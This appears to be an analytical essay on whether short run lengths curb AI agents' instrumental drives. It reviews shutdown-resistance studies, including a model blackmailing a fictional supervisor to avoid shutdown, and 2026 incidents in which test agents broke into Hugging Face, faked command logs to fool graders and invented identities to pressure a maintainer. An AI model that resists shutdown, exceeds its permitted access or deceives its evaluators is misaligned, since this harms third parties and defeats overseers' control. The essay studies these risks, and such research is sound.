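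The researchers had placed weaknesses in the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, thought the results might look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He added that moving 100 gigabytes of data for each copy would attract attention.

Copying was the assigned task, so a model could attempt it without having a goal that extended beyond the end of the run. The test therefore measures ability rather than a wish to survive. That ability still matters for an agent with a short horizon. In the earlier example, an hour of copying was worthwhile in a 24-hour window only if the agent could make working copies in that hour.

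### Why the agents resist

Much of this behaviour fits an agent that is trying to finish its task. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, and in 78 they explained the shortcut in terms of the task. An agent that cares about the task also has no reason to continue once its work is useless. In *ShutdownMod*, non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when agents were told that their task had been cancelled and their changes would not be used. In the developers' sessions, the rate was 0.3 per cent for this message and 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop.

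Models' stated reasons are less reliable evidence. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but still postponed stopping, on the grounds that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". However, about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

Ambiguous instructions explain another part of the behaviour. Gemini's reasoning in the DeepMind quiz showed that it sometimes took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. It considered this possibility in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs in the original version, and in 89 per cent of the far fewer non-compliant runs that remained after the first warning. A model that thinks this may be trying to solve the puzzle without believing that its survival is at stake.

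An agent may also ignore a shutdown request because it cannot verify who sent it. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the instructions about trusted operators, Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's from 0 to 23 per cent. Ignoring an unverified request can be sensible, since the request may be false. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files and query results, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

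But ambiguity can't explain every case. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents had opened the relevant policy before taking the shortcut in 69 of the 83 confirmed cases, though they may not have understood it.

Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about how much these explanations should reassure us. One distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which an agent protects its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself. Another replied that the risk is about the same if an agent concludes anew in every session that survival is useful. That may be true of agents with long tasks, but the distinction is important for an agent with a short task, because its narrow interest in survival ends when the task does.

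A third explanation is that reinforcement learning gives models a habit of finishing tasks. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they reward correct final answers. A commenter on Palisade's post suggested that the models behave as if a hidden grader will mark their work at the end of the episode. The commenter rewrote the instructions so that a model earned points for solving maths problems until it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for shutting down. Adding a line saying that the model would never run again did not appreciably increase resistance to shutdown. The commenter concluded that these models act "myopically", putting the current episode ahead of future ones.

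Palisade got a different result with its own instructions. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when Palisade told them "you will never run again". The models may have been concerned about a future beyond the task, but an agent that cared only about the task would also have more reason to resist, because it would have no other chance to finish its problems. In the commenter's version, shutting down had become the task, so resisting for either reason could not earn the model any points.

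A model may also act from a habit learned in training, without reasoning about time. If training always rewarded finishing a task, the model might come to value finishing for its own sake. It would then keep working even when the result no longer mattered to anyone.

Finally, models may be imitating what they have read. Another commenter on Palisade's post suspected that the phrase "allow yourself to be shut down" appears almost only in stories about rogue AI, so the instruction might lead models to imitate those stories. In a University of California study, AI models acted to preserve one another, and Fortune (2026) mentions that they could have been reproducing patterns from human data.

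The results of an Anthropic experiment are hard to explain solely by models trying to complete their tasks. Claude learned from fictional company emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on the DeepMind post quotes Anthropic's finding that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement system had the same goals as they did. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the scenario.

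Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. This suggests that training text affects how a model responds to a threat of shutdown. The result doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because the training combined stories with principles.

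Of the four explanations, imitation poses the biggest problem for the argument about short horizons. An agent that imitates a fictional character may take on that character's outlook, and fictional machines that resist shutdown usually want to survive for longer than ten minutes. Giving such an agent a ten-minute task would not shorten its horizon. However, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which scores written answers for reasoning about matters such as evading shutdown, cautions that such reasoning does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

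### Experiments that vary the deadline

If Shavit's argument is right, an agent will avoid shutdown less as its horizon gets shorter. To test this, researchers would need to vary the stated deadline, the remaining time or the number of future tasks while keeping everything else the same. A brief search found no experiment that does this and measures shutdown avoidance, resource acquisition or self-improvement. Several tasks in *Instrumental Choices* had deadlines, but none of the eight conditions varied them.

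The closest comparison is the version of the DeepMind quiz that moves the shutdown to the end. With no work left, resistance disappeared. But moving the shutdown also removed the conflict between the two instructions, so the result can't show which change was responsible. The comparison also has only two settings, with work left or none, so it can't show whether resistance declines gradually as the remaining work shrinks.

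One of the six requests in *ShutdownMod* told agents that they had used 95 per cent of their token budget, the amount of text they could process, and ordered them to stop. In the tests without a signature check, non-compliance was higher with this request than with any other, at 20.6 per cent on SWE-bench and 31.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench. After one such warning, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A nearly exhausted budget can therefore make an agent hurry to finish instead of stopping. The requests also differed in other ways, so the budget may not be the only reason for the high rate.

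It is also unclear whether a stated deadline changes an agent's planning, since an agent that loses track of time won't plan for a one-hour window just because its instructions mention one. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that models negotiating within a time limit often did better when told how much time remained, but repeating the original deadline at every turn did not reliably help. Their performance was nearly perfect when the limit was a number of turns instead of clock time. *AgentTime* (2026) describes a related test in which agents had to consider how old their information was, and they kept failing even with timestamps.

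A better experiment would therefore state the horizon in turns. Suppose an agent answers one maths problem per turn and immediately gets a point for each correct answer. A notice then says that the agent will be shut down immediately unless it spends five turns preventing the shutdown. Researchers could vary only the number of turns left in the run. With three turns left, resisting would gain the agent nothing. With ten left, it would gain up to five points, and with 100 left, up to 95. Separately, researchers could tell some agents to expect 1,000 more tasks after this run and others to expect none.

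An agent whose only goal was to maximise its score in the current run would resist with 10 or 100 turns left but not with 3, and promising it later tasks would make no difference. If the promise increased resistance, the agent would seem to have a goal beyond the run. If agents resisted equally often in every condition, and a separate check showed they could count the remaining turns, habit or imitation would explain the resistance better than planning would.

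## Incidents of 2026 in runs of limited length

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent could process only a limited amount of text before its run ended, but many took several days to reach that limit. The episode shows what hundreds of capable agents did in bounded runs with far more time and freedom than in a maths quiz, although nobody designed it to measure planning horizons.

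### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI states in its August 2026 technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations. Some of these are probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do.

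METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week from 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started leaving messages for others in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

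*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat, which let them work out the flag for any task without using the weakness. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

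This search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. OpenAI reports that they then took less than 13 hours to get from a single process to administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives Hugging Face's estimate of tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, so a weekend is a long window for such agents when measured in steps.

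Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report also describes a search for solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR had an AI classifier label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely.

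This disagreement matters little for the question of the horizon. An agent can use either an answer or a trick for fooling the scorer only before it submits its work, so an agent that cared about nothing after its run could have had either motive.

### The UK institute's runs

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller case at the institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that all 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 attempts, about 8 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts can't show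 which model was more prone to such behaviour without the number of attempts per model.

Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports a case in which agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. Approval would have helped with the challenge only if it came before the run ended, so this too fits a short horizon.

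AISI's conditions were permissive. According to Out-Law, AISI had disabled some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they mustn't do there. ExploitGym's instructions were stricter and allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness. OpenAI's agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope.

### What the agents pursued

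The table sorts the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident by goal.

| Goal | What investigators found | Who stood to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Use of exposed credentials, internet access, control of servers | Mostly the agent's current task |
| Cooperation among parallel agents | Shared tools, division of labour, sacrificed runs | Often other agents, sometimes after the helper's run had ended |
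| Deception | Faked records of commands, misleading descriptions of malicious files | Mostly the agent's current task |
| Avoiding shutdown | No reported case, but METR ran no search for it | Unknown |
| Lasting self-improvement | No reported case, but METR ran no search for it | Unknown |

The agents took resources they could get quickly, as the payback argument predicts for a short window. Their reasons sometimes went beyond the task. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help.

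Some of the access outlasted the agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and software that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights over the software store. OpenAI doesn't claim that the earlier agents left these things for their successors. An agent doesn't need long-term plans to leave something that a later one can use, as with the one-day agent that has no reason to clean up.

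A horizon that ends with the run does not explain cooperation as well. Most of these agents freely shared what they found, although they had separate tasks and scores. Redwood Research's point about reward-seekers would suggest that such agents have no common goal. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents.

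Several agents also risked their own runs to get information for the others. Some set up scripts to send details of the scorer to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing from such a message, just as Shavit's one-day agent gains nothing by preparing for its successor.

But these agents often had little to lose. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing would give up 0.2 expected passes so that the others could gain three. An agent with no chance would give up nothing, so even a slight habit of helping could be enough to make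 it volunteer. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early because its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had invented the scripts deleted its own shortly before submitting, after judging the risk to its score greater than the benefit.

The helpers' behaviour doesn't show whether they had a goal beyond their own runs or were following a habit. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

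Cooperation can also make a long project worthwhile for an agent with little time. The agents had used the board for more than two days before they could read files on Hugging Face's servers. An agent that arrived on 11 July could use all of that work immediately. Even if it had only a few hours left, it could join a project that would have taken far too long to start alone.

Agents aimed most of their deception at an automated scorer that they imagined. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which agents had faked the record of a command, always in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Agents also worked around security checks, but METR calls these efforts "fairly myopic" because they dealt with whatever blocked the next move. METR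 found few signs that agents tried to hide from people. In one case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. AISI's agents, by contrast, invented people to put pressure on a maintainer.

There is little evidence on shutdown. METR ran twelve AI-assisted searches of its full set of transcripts, but none was for agents that tried to prolong their own runs. The agents did save notes on the board in case their containers reset, a precaution that takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even over a short horizon. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. METR found no sign that they had expected this, so they had no opportunity to resist. The volunteers that accepted the end of their runs are weak evidence against a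 desire to survive for its own sake, since many of them thought they had nothing left to win.

As for capability gain, the agents wrote and shared many tools that others could use within hours. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent that retrained itself or built a better successor, but OpenAI's training did preserve an improvement from run to run. Agents had used an earlier message board since May, including during training runs, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing the surroundings. Staff erased that board on 6 July, but agents began communicating in the same store again within a day of the tests restarting. No agent had to plan this, since training can carry a useful habit forward, as an owner's selection can.

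### What the incidents leave open

The incidents offer no comparison between similar agents with different horizons, and nobody knows how far ahead the agents were planning.

OpenAI's figures on run length come closest to a comparison. OpenAI gave agents different reasoning budgets, and those with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. Agents with more time ahead of them may have more reason to invest in finding help, but a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board. If every agent had a 1 per cent chance of finding it each hour, about 5 per cent would find it in five hours and about 40 per cent in 50 hours, even if they all planned in the same way. A fairer test would compare agents with large and small budgets over their first five hours. If those with large budgets had joined more often by then, their plans probably reflected the time they had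 left, provided that the agents knew their budgets and were otherwise alike.

Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22 per cent that no model had solved. Similarly, *Instrumental Choices* found that agents took shortcuts mostly when the official procedure was blocked. Agents with impossible tasks also have reason to keep working until their budgets run out, so blocked tasks tend to have longer runs.

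The records also over-represent agents that misbehaved, because METR's transcripts come from agents that had contact with the board or showed signs of the intrusion. If "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, the board's 1,200 users were at most 6 per cent of them. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR can't rule out that it misled them.

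Other incidents may never be discovered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After one of them, an alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. AISI discovered its own incident through unusual data transfers. An agent that quietly gathered resources for later might not trigger any alert, so known incidents could underrepresent patient behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such logs would help here if they recorded how much time each agent had left when it acted.

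### Longer runs

OpenAI calls models that can work persistently for long periods "crucial for solving complex tasks". Some agents in the July tests had budgets far beyond those of its public products. The company also acknowledges that persistence can amplify misalignment, since its agents rarely gave up, and they turned to more unauthorised methods as they continued.

If developers let agents run for longer, the short-window argument will apply to fewer of them. In the earlier example, a ten-hour upgrade that doubles an agent's speed is useless in a one-hour run, but in a three-day run it raises output from 72 units to 124. The incentive to upgrade depends on the agent's planning horizon, which could still be shorter than the run, but the length of the run would no longer ensure that the horizon is too short for the upgrade to be worthwhile.

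Keeping each run short would not have been enough to end the agents' joint project in July, because notes, tools and credentials stayed in the shared store and new agents continued the work. Developers who rely on short runs would therefore also have to control what passes from one run to the next. They can erase shared storage, as OpenAI did on 6 July, but they would also have to make sure training doesn't reward agents for finding a new place to leave messages.
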